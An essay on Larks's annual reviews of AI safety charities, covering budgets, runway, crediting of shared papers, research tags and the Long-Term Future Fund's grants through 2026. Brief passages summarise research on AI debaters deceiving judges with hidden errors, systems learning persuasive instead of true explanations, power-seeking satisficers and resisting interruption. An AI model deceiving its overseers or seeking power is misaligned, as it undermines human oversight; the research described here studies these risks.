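| MIRI | $30,000,000 | $6,000,000 | 5.0 years | $21,000,000 more |
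| GCRI | $600,000 | $350,000 | 1.7 years | $75,000 more |
| AI Impacts | $340,000 | $650,000 | 0.5 years | $635,000 less |

Larks gave slightly different figures for CHAI (6.2 years) and MIRI (5.2 years), presumably because the published amounts were rounded. MIRI's large reserves came from some big cryptocurrency donations, and it was not running a fundraiser. Only AI Impacts had reserves for less than 18 months.

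AI Impacts had spent only $240,000 in 2021, however, and at that rate its reserves would have lasted 17 months. Nearly all of the shortfall came from its plan to hire more people. A short runway can therefore mean that an organization is struggling and may have to close without new money, or that it has ambitious plans and can hire fewer people if the money doesn't come. A donor should respond differently in each case.

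Charities understandably prefer larger reserves than donors want them to have. Larks thought that idle money could fund research elsewhere, and in 2018 described what might happen if the two sides never agreed. A charity might spend $1 million a year, have $1 million in reserve and want two years' runway, while its donors think one year is enough. The charity would halve its spending to make the money last. Its donors would then see two years of reserves and stop giving until only one year was left, so the charity would cut its spending again. In theory its budget would eventually fall to zero and the donations would go to groups that spend them faster, which Larks regarded as a good outcome.

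The date of the emails also affected the results. GCRI received $250,000 late in 2018, after some other organizations had already sent Larks their figures. Larks wondered whether it was fair to count the gift, since every charity looks richer as the December giving season goes on.

### Comparing output with budget

GCRI spent about $117,000 in 2017 and MIRI spent about $1.9 million, roughly sixteen times as much. Larks discussed six new papers or chapters from GCRI and six papers from MIRI. That works out to spending of about $19,500 per paper or chapter for GCRI and $317,000 per paper for MIRI, though Larks did not calculate these figures.

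Counting papers is a crude measure. Two of GCRI's six were general introductions to catastrophic risks, and another analysed nuclear war and comets. Half of MIRI's restated older ideas, and the count leaves out its forum posts. Removing the three weaker or less relevant papers from each list doubles the cost per paper for both organizations, so the ratio stays the same. A MIRI paper therefore had to be worth about sixteen times as much as a GCRI paper to be equally good value.

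Some people would accept MIRI's limited disclosure because nobody else was likely to do its work. GCRI's work was more conventional, but Larks found its spending "shockingly low" for what it produced.

All of this is about average cost-effectiveness, and the next $100,000 might have a quite different effect. In 2018 Seth Baum was GCRI's only full-time researcher and seemed to have produced a large majority of its work. Since he already worked full time, more money would pay for more hours from his colleagues, whose output might be higher or lower than his. Larks thought that making part-time staff full-time was a fairly safe way to grow. But small organizations often depend on unusually productive founders who will work for very little, and Larks had the impression that many such organizations became less productive as they expanded.

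GCRI's spending rose from $140,000 in 2018 to $250,000 in 2019, when it hired a second full-time employee, yet it published somewhat fewer papers. GCRI said that some papers were due out soon and that it had been prioritizing quality over quantity. One year is too little to judge the effect of the extra money, but a donor in 2018 who expected the earlier rate of output to continue would have been disappointed.

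The same caution applies to MIRI. In 2017 it planned to raise its annual spending to $3.5 million by 2019, partly to fund a new engineering team. Papers by its mathematicians were a poor guide to what the engineers would produce.

### When the papers or the accounts were missing

Larks needed to see both an organization's output and its spending to compare them. CSER's website was empty in 2016, which left nothing to compare with its budget. CSER had, however, been largely responsible for winning £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, for a new institute in Cambridge to study the future of intelligence. Larks counted this as a good use of CSER's money but wondered how the new institute would find staff when CSER itself was having trouble hiring. Most of CSER's researchers had been there for only a few months, so the empty website was weak evidence about how good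 they were, but it still left an outside donor with no reason to prefer CSER to organizations whose work was already public.

In 2017, FHI asked Larks to leave it out of the analysis, and Larks agreed to say nothing about whether it was a good place to donate. Larks was disappointed, because FHI had an impressive list of publications and would have been a strong candidate. The review still mentioned a couple of them. In one, a team trained a program to recognize and block catastrophic mistakes by another program that was learning to play video games. The team concluded that the method would not work for more complicated tasks, and Larks admired them for publishing a negative result.

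FHI's papers were public, so Larks could have reviewed them without its permission. This would have helped donors more, since they had used the previous edition to choose between MIRI and FHI and now had information about only one. Organizations that expect a bad review also have the most to gain from opting out. Nothing suggests that this was FHI's motive, but if Larks always agreed to such requests, the comparison would include only organizations willing to be reviewed.

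FHI was back in the review by 2021, but it could not share any financial information because Oxford University had temporarily banned it from fundraising. Larks did not know the reason for the ban. He discussed seven papers and called one excellent, but could only guess that FHI's budget was relatively large. FHI apparently had enough money to last until fundraising resumed, which was expected in the new year, so donors had little reason to hurry. They also could not tell what FHI's research had cost or how much more money it could use.

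### Secret research

In November 2018, MIRI made its work much harder for Larks to review. It announced that "most results discovered within MIRI will remain internal-only" unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected publication to make AI safer. MIRI kept research private because it thought some ideas about making AI safe might also help people build dangerous AI sooner.

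Larks had known for about a year that MIRI planned some secret research, but had expected it to supplement the public work. Instead, almost everything would be secret. MIRI published "essentially nothing" in 2018, apart from a few expository posts and papers with outside co-authors, while its 2019 budget was about $4.8 million. Larks also knew of a 2010 result that MIRI had decided not to publish for similar reasons and had never released. Larks suspected that everyone might have forgotten about it.

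Larks thought there were good reasons for the policy. If donors funded only work they could read, researchers would either feel pressure to publish dangerous ideas or avoid working on them. Some secret research might be necessary to prevent a catastrophe, and it was not clear that anyone else would do it much better than MIRI.

But paying an organization because it says its secret work is important invites abuse. An organization might publish nothing because it had failed to discover anything, because its staff enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets, or because they were doing something bad and did not want to be caught. In 2019 Larks added that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested that they at least believed in their work. But talented people have spent years on pointless projects, and isolation makes it harder for anyone to tell them so. The field would also look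 less productive to potential recruits if it hid its best research.

Larks considered several solutions. The simplest was to rely on the researchers' character. If they followed strict moral rules that a donor understood and trusted, the donor could believe what they said about their work. Larks did not think MIRI or many other organizations met this standard. Another option was to hope that employees would reveal wrongdoing while keeping dangerous ideas secret. That might expose fraud, but it would do little about honest research that was making no progress, because employees would have no wrongdoing to report.

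The most practical suggestion was for large donors to read the secret work and vouch for it. Small donors could then follow their lead, or MIRI could decide it no longer needed small donors. Larks noted that if MIRI was already doing this, it had not said so publicly.

Similarly, Open Philanthropy's advisers had seen *Logical Induction* in confidence before MIRI published it. The public could later read the paper and judge whether the advisers had been right to be impressed, but under the new policy outsiders might never get that chance. The people MIRI would trust with its secrets would also probably be its friends, and Larks had long worried about funders favoring their own friends.

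Rethink Priorities, which does much of its work on commission, also kept some of its reports private, but this concerned Larks less because the organizations that paid for the reports could read them. Nobody outside MIRI was known to have access to the research from its secret programme. Larks gave MIRI little credit for the programme, and so had little to revise when MIRI called the results disappointing in December 2020.

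Larks's readers also sometimes had to rely on an insider. In the 2018 entry on GCRI, Larks said the organization had shared some information in confidence and warned that it might have affected the overall conclusion. Readers could not find out what the information was or whether it counted for or against GCRI.

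## Papers and research agendas shared between organizations

To compare an organization's papers with its spending, Larks first had to decide which papers belonged to it. In 2016 nearly every paper in the field had several authors, often at different institutions. Three of the five papers Larks considered the year's most valuable had authors at more than one institution.

### The crediting rules

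In 2016 Larks generally gave most of the credit for a shared paper to the first author's organization, because in most academic fields the first author does most of the work and the other shares drop off sharply. Larks noted that economics is an exception, since authors there tend to be listed alphabetically. If someone belonged to both a university and an existential-risk organization, Larks credited the existential-risk organization. Larks used judgment in the remaining cases, such as counting Stuart Armstrong's work as FHI's although he had ties to both FHI and MIRI.

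*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, by Jan Leike and two MIRI researchers, is one example. An agent that learns by updating its initial beliefs can never come to expect something it initially thought impossible, which is a problem if it meets agents too complicated to be among the possibilities it considers. The paper describes a class of agents that all give some probability to every other agent in the class. Larks gave MIRI only partial credit because Leike was the first author and had worked on the paper at the Australian National University. Larks didn't specify how much credit MIRI received, but mentioned that some of the underlying ideas came from Paul Christiano.

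Larks did not always assign credit by author order. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a paper on letting people interrupt a learning system without teaching it to resist, lists Laurent Orseau of DeepMind first and Armstrong second, so a strict first-author rule would have given FHI no credit. Larks discussed the paper as Armstrong's, called it a collaboration between FHI and DeepMind, and described such work with leading AI researchers as "incredibly valuable". Larks acknowledged a possible objection to the whole policy, which is that if outside co-authors help the field grow, an organization shouldn't lose credit for having them.

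FHI also shared three works on policy with the Global Priorities Project. Their lead author, Owen Cotton-Barratt, listed both affiliations, and Larks printed the same passage about the works in both organizations' entries. This helped anyone reading only one entry, but a donor who compared each entry with its organization's budget would have counted the research twice and overestimated how much both organizations produced for their money.

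Larks had a tidier system by 2018 and still used it in the 2021 edition. A paper got a full paragraph under its first author's organization and was listed by title only under the other authors' organizations. The paragraph usually ended by naming those other organizations.

Listing papers under the first author's organization avoided double counting but could understate the work of organizations that mostly helped with other people's papers. *Future Proof* (2021), a report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks, appeared in FHI's entry because its first author, Toby Ord, worked there. Larks thought it did a significantly better job than many earlier policy papers. The next two authors were Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, the founders of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that brings research on extreme risks to the British government. The think tank's entry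 had no paragraph about research, so a donor who read only that entry would have missed Larks's praise. The note on co-authors in FHI's entry didn't mention the think tank either.

Alphabetical order may have caused a similar problem. The Global Priorities Institute hosted a 2021 paper by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas on tiny probabilities of enormous value. Beckstead's name came first, and Larks listed the paper under Open Philanthropy, a funder that wasn't seeking donations from the public.

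Even the first author's affiliation could be hard to determine. After the 2021 edition appeared, a reader pointed out that Larks had listed a paper as led by another organization when its first author, David, was a CHAI intern at the time, according to a footnote on its first page. That made it entirely a CHAI paper. It was almost certainly *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, by David Lindner and three colleagues. Larks corrected the mistake, and CHAI's entry now has a paragraph on the paper. The paragraph still ends with a note that CHAI researchers were "also" among the authors, apparently left over from the earlier version.

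### Whole, first-author and fractional counting

Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, has standard ways to divide up shared papers. Three of them are useful here:

whole count = number of papers with at least one author at the organization

first-author count = number of papers whose first author is at the organization

fractional count = sum over all papers of (authors at the organization ÷ all authors)

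Whole counting credits every participating organization with a full paper, so the organizations' totals can add up to more papers than exist. Under fractional and first-author counting, each paper counts once in total, provided each author has one affiliation. The correction to Lindner's paper left CHAI's whole count unchanged but raised its fractional count from 3/4 to 1 and its first-author count from 0 to 1.

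Larks's 2016 edition came closest to counting papers by first author, with exceptions. The counting method matters a great deal for *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Larks called "arguably the best paper of the year". It set out practical problems that ordinary machine learning researchers could work on, such as how to stop a system from finding loopholes in its objective and how to supervise a system when people have time to check only some of what it does. A White House report on AI mentioned the paper.

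"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has six authors. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley, and John Schulman at OpenAI.

| Organization | Authors | Whole count | First-author count | Fractional count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
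| Stanford | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| UC Berkeley | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| MIRI, FHI and the other charities under review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CHAI gets no credit for "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" through Christiano's Berkeley affiliation, because it opened two months after the paper came out. OpenAI was the only organization under review with an author on the paper, and it had little need for donations. However a donor assigned credit, the paper gave no reason to prefer MIRI to FHI, or either to GCRI.

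Larks was inconsistent about whether to credit OpenAI with *Concrete Problems*. The OpenAI entry mentions the paper as an example of the good work being done there, but later in the same edition Larks wrote that none of the organizations already discussed had published it. The first statement fits whole counting, which credits every author's organization, while the second fits first-author counting, which credits only the first author's.

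The method also affects the comparison between MIRI and FHI. Larks didn't add up the five best papers of 2016 in this way, but the totals are easy to work out if Armstrong counts as FHI's:

| Method | MIRI | FHI |
|---|---|---|
| Whole count | 3 | 1 |
| First-author count | 2 | 0 |
| Fractional count | 2.67 | 0.5 |

MIRI comes out ahead however authors are counted, with ratios ranging from 3:1 to 2:0. There are too few papers for a donor to put much weight on the exact ratio. Larks also thought FHI's work was more likely to prove useful, which counting authors doesn't measure.

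### Credit for people who were not authors

An organization can contribute as much to a paper through funding and advice as through authorship. Christiano had a grant from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston charity that was distributing $10 million from Elon Musk, while he worked on *Concrete Problems*. Larks mentioned the grant but described the paper as not really linked to any of the organizations under review.

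Larks originally planned to judge FLI by the research it funded, and read more than 26 of the papers. But many of the grants Larks valued most had gone to organizations such as MIRI and FHI, which donors could support directly. If Larks had credited FLI for those papers, donors would have learned little about what they gained by giving through FLI. A paper by Steinhardt and colleagues on getting useful work out of unreliable contributors was an exception, because Larks could see no other way for donors to have supported it.

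It was also hard to decide how much credit MIRI deserved for work from the workshops it sponsored for outside researchers. One workshop led to a paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues on whether a rational agent would change its own goals. Larks suggested that MIRI should perhaps not get much credit, because so much good work was already coming out of Everitt's university. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's (BERI) contributions, by contrast, were easy to miss. BERI did not require the university groups it supported to acknowledge it, so some of the papers it helped with did not mention it.

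### A database of who produced what

In December 2020, Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel published *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a more systematic attempt to assign papers to organizations. It collected research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly. Riedel had helped check Larks's first edition. He and Deibel wanted to help donors assess organizations and to give later projects a bibliography to build on.

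Riedel and Deibel tried to find everything that 17 organizations working on safety had produced since 2016 in traditional formats, such as journal articles, conference papers and books, which came to about 360 items. Their database also included about 570 other items, such as older papers and blog posts, but they did not try to make this part complete. They left out research that would probably have existed even if nobody worried about transformative AI. Larks treated the same consideration, replaceability, as a matter of degree.

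Riedel and Deibel linked a paper to an organization if an author gave it as an affiliation or the paper acknowledged its funding. They made a few exceptions when an organization told them it had supported an author without being mentioned, or had contributed little to a paper. They split the credit for each paper and its citations equally among the linked organizations, and called the shares of papers "fractional papers". They knew the organizations' real contributions were unlikely to be equal, but working out the true shares would have taken too long.

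Their fractions differ from the author-based ones above because only the 17 organizations could receive credit. If a paper has nine authors at ordinary universities and one at FHI, FHI gets 1/10 of the credit when it is divided by author, but all of it under the database's rule. For *Concrete Problems*, the rule would seem to give half the credit to OpenAI for Schulman, half to FLI for Christiano's grant, and none to Google Brain, where half the authors worked. The rule is reasonable for comparing safety organizations with each other, but it overstates how much of the research they did themselves.

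In the 2020 edition, Larks used the database to rank organizations by citations from 2016 to 2020. FHI had by far the most for what Riedel and Deibel called "meta safety", which covers forecasting, policy and strategy. GCRI came second, which is impressive for such a small organization, and Larks put both CSER and another Cambridge institute, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, third. For technical safety, CHAI came second, and Larks put both MIRI and OpenAI third. At least one of these third-place rankings was wrong unless both pairs were tied.

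The trend in yearly output also depended on what Riedel and Deibel counted in their database. Technical papers from the 17 organizations fell by about a third, from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. Papers with no link to those organizations rose from 19 to 32, so the total fell only from 92 to 82. When they added blog posts and other web content, the total rose from 125 to 161, though their choice of web content was haphazard.

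Riedel and Deibel could not tell what had caused the drop in papers. Researchers may have been moving to other employers or publishing less formally, the pandemic may have disrupted their work, or the organizations may not yet have reported all their new papers. The drop made Riedel and Deibel unwilling to examine how each organization's output had changed from year to year, which a donor reading Larks's reviews every December would have wanted to know.

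Dates were another difficulty, because Riedel and Deibel dated a manuscript by its first appearance but changed the date when a journal or conference published it. A MIRI paper on decision theory available since at least 2017 therefore counted towards 2020. Apart from some blog posts, MIRI's only items for 2020 were old papers of this kind. Riedel and Deibel warned that counting papers or citations had "massive" drawbacks, since citations mostly measure how much people discuss a paper. The database was probably more useful as a reading list, and in August 2021 the website *AI Safety Papers* made it easier to browse.

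### One agenda in seven entries

Following a research agenda that several organizations share is harder than dividing a paper between two of them. The best example is Christiano's work on scaling human oversight, which means finding ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

In his main proposal, iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from several copies of an AI assistant, each working on part of it. Developers then train a new assistant to give the combined answer directly. The person works with copies of the new assistant on harder questions, and the cycle repeats. He hopes that a person with several assistants will always know enough to supervise the next one's training.

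In the 2018 edition, the most detailed criticism of this idea was in MIRI's entry, where Larks included an exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Christiano and noted that OpenAI researchers were also authors. Yudkowsky doubted that a group of well-behaved assistants would necessarily be well behaved as a whole. He thought guaranteeing this would be about as hard as the original alignment problem, and that any small failure would grow with every cycle. He also thought some problems might need one mind to think for a long time, so adding assistants would not help. He expected the method to be far too slow because it needed so much human input. Larks found the exchange interesting but not as clear as it could have been.

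Ought's experiments addressed part of this dispute. Its staff divided questions into pieces and gave them to people who could not see the rest, to find out whether the partial answers would combine into a good one. They later used the same approach for the easier task of checking an existing answer. In work Larks covered in 2020, William Saunders and colleagues had people check arguments about film reviews one step at a time, with one participant trying to help and another trying to mislead. The arguments were only two levels deep, and Larks did not find the results very encouraging. Larks described Ought as "basically testing Paul Christiano's ideas".

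At OpenAI, Beth Barnes and Christiano were working on a related method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides who is right. By early 2020 they had found that dishonest debaters could exploit ambiguous wording, and had added a form of cross-examination to keep debaters consistent. That December they reported a more serious problem, which they found could come up quite often. A dishonest debater can make an argument so long and complicated that even an opponent who knows it is wrong can't show where the mistake is.

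This result also counted against Ought's approach, which likewise relied on finding the faulty step in an argument. But the 2021 edition included it in OpenAI's entry and not in Ought's. To learn about it there, a donor considering Ought would have had to read about OpenAI, which did not need their money.

Chi Nguyen wrote an introduction to iterated amplification while at FHI, with comments from Christiano, so Larks put it in FHI's entry for 2020. Larks considered it probably the best explanation of iterated amplification so far. The same entry included a paper by Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey on when debate favors telling the truth.

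By the 2021 edition, Christiano was continuing this work at ARC, whose entry covered three of his posts. Two dealt with a system trained to explain what it is doing. The system might learn to give the true explanation or whatever explanation people find persuasive, and the training could reward both equally. The third was a story about people gradually handing decisions to AI systems they understand less and less.

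Redwood Research, a new organization in Berkeley, aimed to test theoretical ideas from ARC and others on real systems. Its first project was to make a language model continue stories without describing violence. Redwood wanted to find efficient ways to build such a restriction into a model, so that developers might later use the same methods for restrictions such as "don't be deceitful". Open Philanthropy's entry contained another closely related piece, by Ajeya Cotra, which Larks rated excellent. Cotra proposed testing whether AI could help ordinary people match experts at some task, since experts could then check whether the method had worked.

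Someone who read only the entries of charities seeking money would therefore have seen a fraction of the evidence about this agenda. The yearly format also separated Yudkowsky's objections from the experiments that came two and three years later. Larks generally thought papers on strategy added little, but made an exception for papers on whether amplification was more promising than a rival approach, such as having a machine learn what people want by cooperating with them. The reviews never made that comparison at length, and it would have fit awkwardly in an organization's entry.

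### Topic tags

Larks introduced tags in 2019 so that readers could search the document for a term such as #Amplification and jump from one relevant paper to the next. This worked fairly well in the 2020 edition, where searching for #Amplification found five items in the entries of three organizations. In the 2021 edition, the same search found only one item, as the table of examples shows.

| Edition | Entry | Work | Tag |
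|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | FHI | Nguyen's introduction to iterated amplification | Amplification |
| 2020 | FHI | Kovařík and Carey on truth-telling in debate | Amplification |
| 2020 | OpenAI | Barnes and Christiano on cross-examination | Amplification |
| 2020 | Ought | Saunders and colleagues on checking arguments | Amplification |
| 2020 | Ought | Plans for software to help with forecasting | Amplification |
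| 2021 | OpenAI | Barnes and Christiano on arguments with hidden mistakes | Amplification |
| 2021 | ARC | Christiano's two posts on honest explanations | Interpretability |
| 2021 | ARC | Christiano's story about losing control | Scenarios |
| 2021 | Redwood | The project on non-violent stories | Obstruction |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Cotra's proposal | Strategy |
| 2021 | Ought | A test of how well models classify text | Capabilities |

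Most of these tags are defensible individually. For example, finding out whether a model's explanation is true is closely related to interpretability. But Larks normally gave each item just one tag, and a post can be about both interpretability and human oversight.

The 21 tags on the 2021 list also mixed subjects, such as "Robustness", with types of writing, such as "Overview", "Translation" and "Fiction". An introduction to interpretability for policymakers got the tag "Overview", so anyone searching for interpretability by tag would have missed it. Six tags, including "Amplification" and "Robustness", applied to only one item each. Another tag, "Careers", appeared in the text but not on the list.

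It was even harder to follow a subject over several years because the tag names changed. "Politics" in 2020 seems to have become "Policy" in 2021, and "NearAI" became "NearTerm". Larks sensibly advised searching for several tags, but a newcomer would not have known to look under "Obstruction" for work inspired by ARC.

The one paper with the "Amplification" tag in 2021 came from OpenAI, which was not seeking donations from the public. Neither were ARC and Redwood. Ought was, but its only paper in the edition had the tag "Capabilities", and one reader commented that its new research assistant, Elicit, didn't seem to have much to do with alignment. An Ought co-founder replied that Elicit continued the earlier experiments by splitting a research question into smaller tasks that people could understand, with language models doing some of the work that human participants had done before. Donors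 who wanted to support Christiano's agenda that year could consider at least one charity, Ought, but would have had trouble finding it by searching for the agenda's name.

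## Researchers without an organization

Larks put research from outside the organizations under review in a separate section near the end. In 2016 this section, "Other Papers", covered two papers, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and one on the difficulty of confining a dangerous AI to a secure "box". By 2021 it was called "Other Research" and had 20 items. Larks had given priority to papers that might affect a donation to some organization, and asked researchers whose work was overlooked not to take it as an insult.

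Most of the 20 items did not come from independent researchers. Eleven had co-authors at organizations with their own entries, such as CHAI and GCRI. Three were by John Wentworth and Alex Turner, who were not on the staff of any organization under review. The others included a United Nations report and a short story.

One of Wentworth's two pieces, *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, connects pursuing a goal with compressing information. Suppose u(x) measures how good an outcome x is, and a model gives each outcome the probability

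p(x) = 2^u(x) ÷ Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The most efficient code for this model describes x in −log₂ p(x) bits, which equals log₂ Z − u(x). Each extra unit of utility therefore shortens the description by one bit, so an agent that makes the world as good as possible also makes it as easy as possible to describe. Larks found the idea obvious after reading it, though probably not before.

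In *Satisficers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner argues that even agents that accept any good enough outcome, instead of looking for the best one, tend to seek power. An agent that controls its surroundings can reach more outcomes than one that doesn't, so for most goals, more of the acceptable outcomes require control. Larks thought this was bad news for attempts to make AI safe by making it unambitious.

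Wentworth had no employer. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), his other piece in the review, he described leaving a data science job in late 2018, trying a few things for a year, and getting his first grant in late 2019. Several of his grants came from the LTFF. Turner also had LTFF grants. He did have an institution, as a doctoral student at Oregon State University, but a gift to the university would hardly have been a way to support his work.

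Larks's opinions of these pieces were much like those in an organization's entry, but came without a budget, runway or donation link. Wentworth's post did give his expected income for that year, about $90,000. MIRI planned to spend about 67 times as much in 2022. Larks did not make this comparison, and one person's income is only a rough substitute for a budget. A runway figure would have been even less informative, since a researcher whose grant runs out can take a job and perhaps return to research later.

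### The Long-Term Future Fund in 2021

A grantmaking fund could provide most of what was missing. It could find researchers whom donors would never hear about, assess their plans and pay them. Donors could give to a single institution with a record of grants. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) offered donors this option by 2021.

Larks estimated that the LTFF granted about $4.96 million in 2021, with about 66% going to work relevant to AI and 85% to grants Larks would also have made. The estimate included the year's largest grant, $572,000 for forecasting tournaments on existential risk. Another donor covered $372,000 of that grant, according to an update to the fund's own report, Bergal's *July 2021* (2021), so the fund's total was closer to $4.6 million.

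Larks sorted the grants by type but did not publish the percentages because the classification was informal. Larks was most excited about grants for individual research, events or online platforms, and generally sceptical about grants for people to study on their own. A few grants were hard to classify, such as those that gave extra income to researchers who already had a stipend but might work better without money worries.

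Larks also described grants to large organizations as a mild "tax" on donors, who could have chosen those organizations themselves. For example, one of the year's five largest grants was $250,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which was asking the public for donations anyway.

Larks credited the LTFF with making independent safety research a viable career, and cited Wentworth's post as evidence. Wentworth himself made the narrower claim that the LTFF was the best funder for this kind of research. He said an application took him about a day and a decision usually came within about a month, but he had already received several grants and knew some of the people who made the decisions. His experience shows that the career was possible, but not how many others could follow it.

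Wentworth also passed on advice from Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers. Applicants usually had to write an application that showed they understood the alignment problem and had a serious plan, get a reference from someone the managers trusted, or have public writing that showed the same understanding. Wentworth expected most newcomers to rely on public writing, so they had to build a track record before anyone paid them.

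### What donors could find out

Larks gave to the LTFF that year but was "quite concerned" about its lack of transparency. On 20 December 2021 its website still listed April's grant round as the latest, although two more had followed. The published total left out 55 grants worth about $3.5 million, roughly 70% of what Larks thought the fund had given that year. The website also didn't mention the temporary managers who had helped choose the grants. Larks knew about the missing grants only because the fund had shared drafts privately.

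Those gaps looked like oversights, but the fund allowed anonymous grants deliberately. It made one in 2020, worth roughly 3% of its giving, and then began letting people apply anonymously. Larks understood that this would attract good applicants who disliked publicity. But donors who don't know who received a grant can't check what the money produced or whether the recipient was a friend of the managers.

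The fund had once been much more open. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) reported on a round of $875,150 for 21 recipients and included some of the reasoning behind the grants. Habryka answered readers' questions about it. Such write-ups also exposed the fund to harsh criticism of some of its choices.

### Checking the grants two years later

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) investigated what had become of the fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019. Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each recipient, then judged whether the grant had met expectations. The review was deliberately quick, and Sempere did not contact most recipients. Sempere excluded five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest.

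| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations, and they received 41% of the money. If all six grants with unclear outcomes had also gone well, the share would rise to 74%. Sempere followed up on some recipients with little online presence and found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so a quick search probably misses some of what the fund achieved.

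The ratings measure how well each grant did against expectations, not how much it reduced the risk from AI. A $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment, was rated among the most successful. His videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant and 107,000 in the two years after it. Sempere estimated the cost at around 7 cents a view, but could not tell whether the viewers had become researchers or donors. Another grant, of $50,000, went to a community centre in Moscow. Its organizer reported that the money had kept the centre open until it could support itself.

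People who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. This supports Larks's preference for past results, even when funding individuals, but that preference also favours people who can afford to work unpaid for a while.

Sempere assessed each grant but published only two of the assessments, as examples, and shared the rest with some of the fund's managers. A bad public review might hurt a researcher who had taken a sensible risk, and a mistaken one could do even more damage. Larks could call a year at MIRI disappointing without singling anyone out, but a review of an individual grant is usually a review of one person. Donors could therefore see the totals but not how most of the individual grants had turned out.

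Larks called the retrospective excellent and thought it reflected quite well on the LTFF. Several of Sempere's readers pointed out that the fund had changed a good deal since 2018, which made the retrospective weaker evidence about the fund as it was when Larks reviewed it.

### Evaluating the evaluators

Donors who give to a fund have to evaluate the fund instead of individual researchers, which Larks jokingly called the "Organisation Evaluator Organisation Evaluation Problem". This is easier in one respect, because a fund makes dozens of grants and luck affects its record less than it affects one researcher's. The 23 grants Sempere reviewed are some evidence of the managers' judgement, even though six outcomes are unknown.

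But a fund's record also depends on a few individuals. Asya Bergal wrote *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) as she stepped down as the fund's chair. It reports that managers generally worked on the fund for 3 to 10 hours a week and that turnover was high. In 2020 they funded 34 of 211 applications, for about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023 they funded 263 of 878, for about $9.1 million. By then, only one manager looked closely at most applications, and Bergal gave a second opinion.

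Bergal stopped requiring detailed reports because the managers were overwhelmed with applications, and also stopped requiring every grant to be public. Bergal defended both decisions by arguing that the fund could make more good grants, though it would contribute less to public knowledge. The decisions may have been right for the researchers who got the money, but they left donors with less evidence about the fund's giving, which had grown sevenfold.

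In a comment, a former manager was sceptical of a system that "moved money primarily within existing social circles with relatively little supervision". Larks had the same worry about donors backing researchers they knew. If a fund's managers know the applicants, giving through the fund does not remove this bias and makes the donor less likely to notice it.

A cautious donor could also consult Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to donate and investigates whether donors should rely on particular evaluators and funds. In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), it recommended the LTFF as a top-rated fund. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) listed a new evaluation of the LTFF among the charity's next priorities.

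The LTFF announced its closure in August 2026, before Giving What We Can had renewed its recommendation of the fund. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), Giving What We Can decided that its evaluation of the LTFF could not carry over to the replacement, which had a new team and a different scope. Giving What We Can had approached eight possible evaluators of work on global catastrophic risks that year, but only a fund for nuclear weapons policy was ready. Some donations made to Giving What We Can's own catastrophic-risk fund from October would therefore have to wait until 2027.

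Delegating solves the problem of paying individual researchers, but someone still has to judge them, and donors at each level of delegation have less direct evidence about the research than the people below them.

### Individual funding in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the LTFF had shrunk to 20 grants worth $1.2 million, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Other funders had moved into the field, and the managers wanted to do other work. Caleb Parikh, the fund's outgoing head, also blamed legal complexity in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). Some of the grants that excited him most, including some to individuals, took a disproportionate amount of time and created risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund.

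Parikh did not want to pass on the LTFF's name because its record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement". The managers planned to direct about $2.8 million of the remaining money themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that can also fund individuals. Each funder there chooses which evaluators to defer to and how much weight to give each. Larks had joked about a similar arrangement.

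About $0.9 million more went to start the replacement, the Transformative AI Fund. Individuals can apply, but *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) argues that the field mainly lacks organizations that can use large donations. The new fund promised quarterly reports with examples of its reasoning. It also plans to include private grants in the totals without naming the recipients. This would answer much of Larks's complaint about disclosure if the reports appear on time.

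Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, gives budgets to people it calls regrantors, who can make grants without a committee's approval. For each grant, Manifund publishes the regrantor's name, the recipient, the amount and the reasons, and it suggests that people who need privacy apply elsewhere. Unlike Sempere's private reviews, these public records let donors examine each of a regrantor's choices.

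Someone still has to choose the regrantors. The Manifund post *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026) recommends choosing people with good taste, access to promising projects and the energy to pursue them, and proposes giving each a budget of $50,000. *Regranting in 2026* (2026), also from Manifund, suggests giving more to regrantors who make good grants. This applies the researcher-centric approach to regrantors, with the advantage that the evidence is public.

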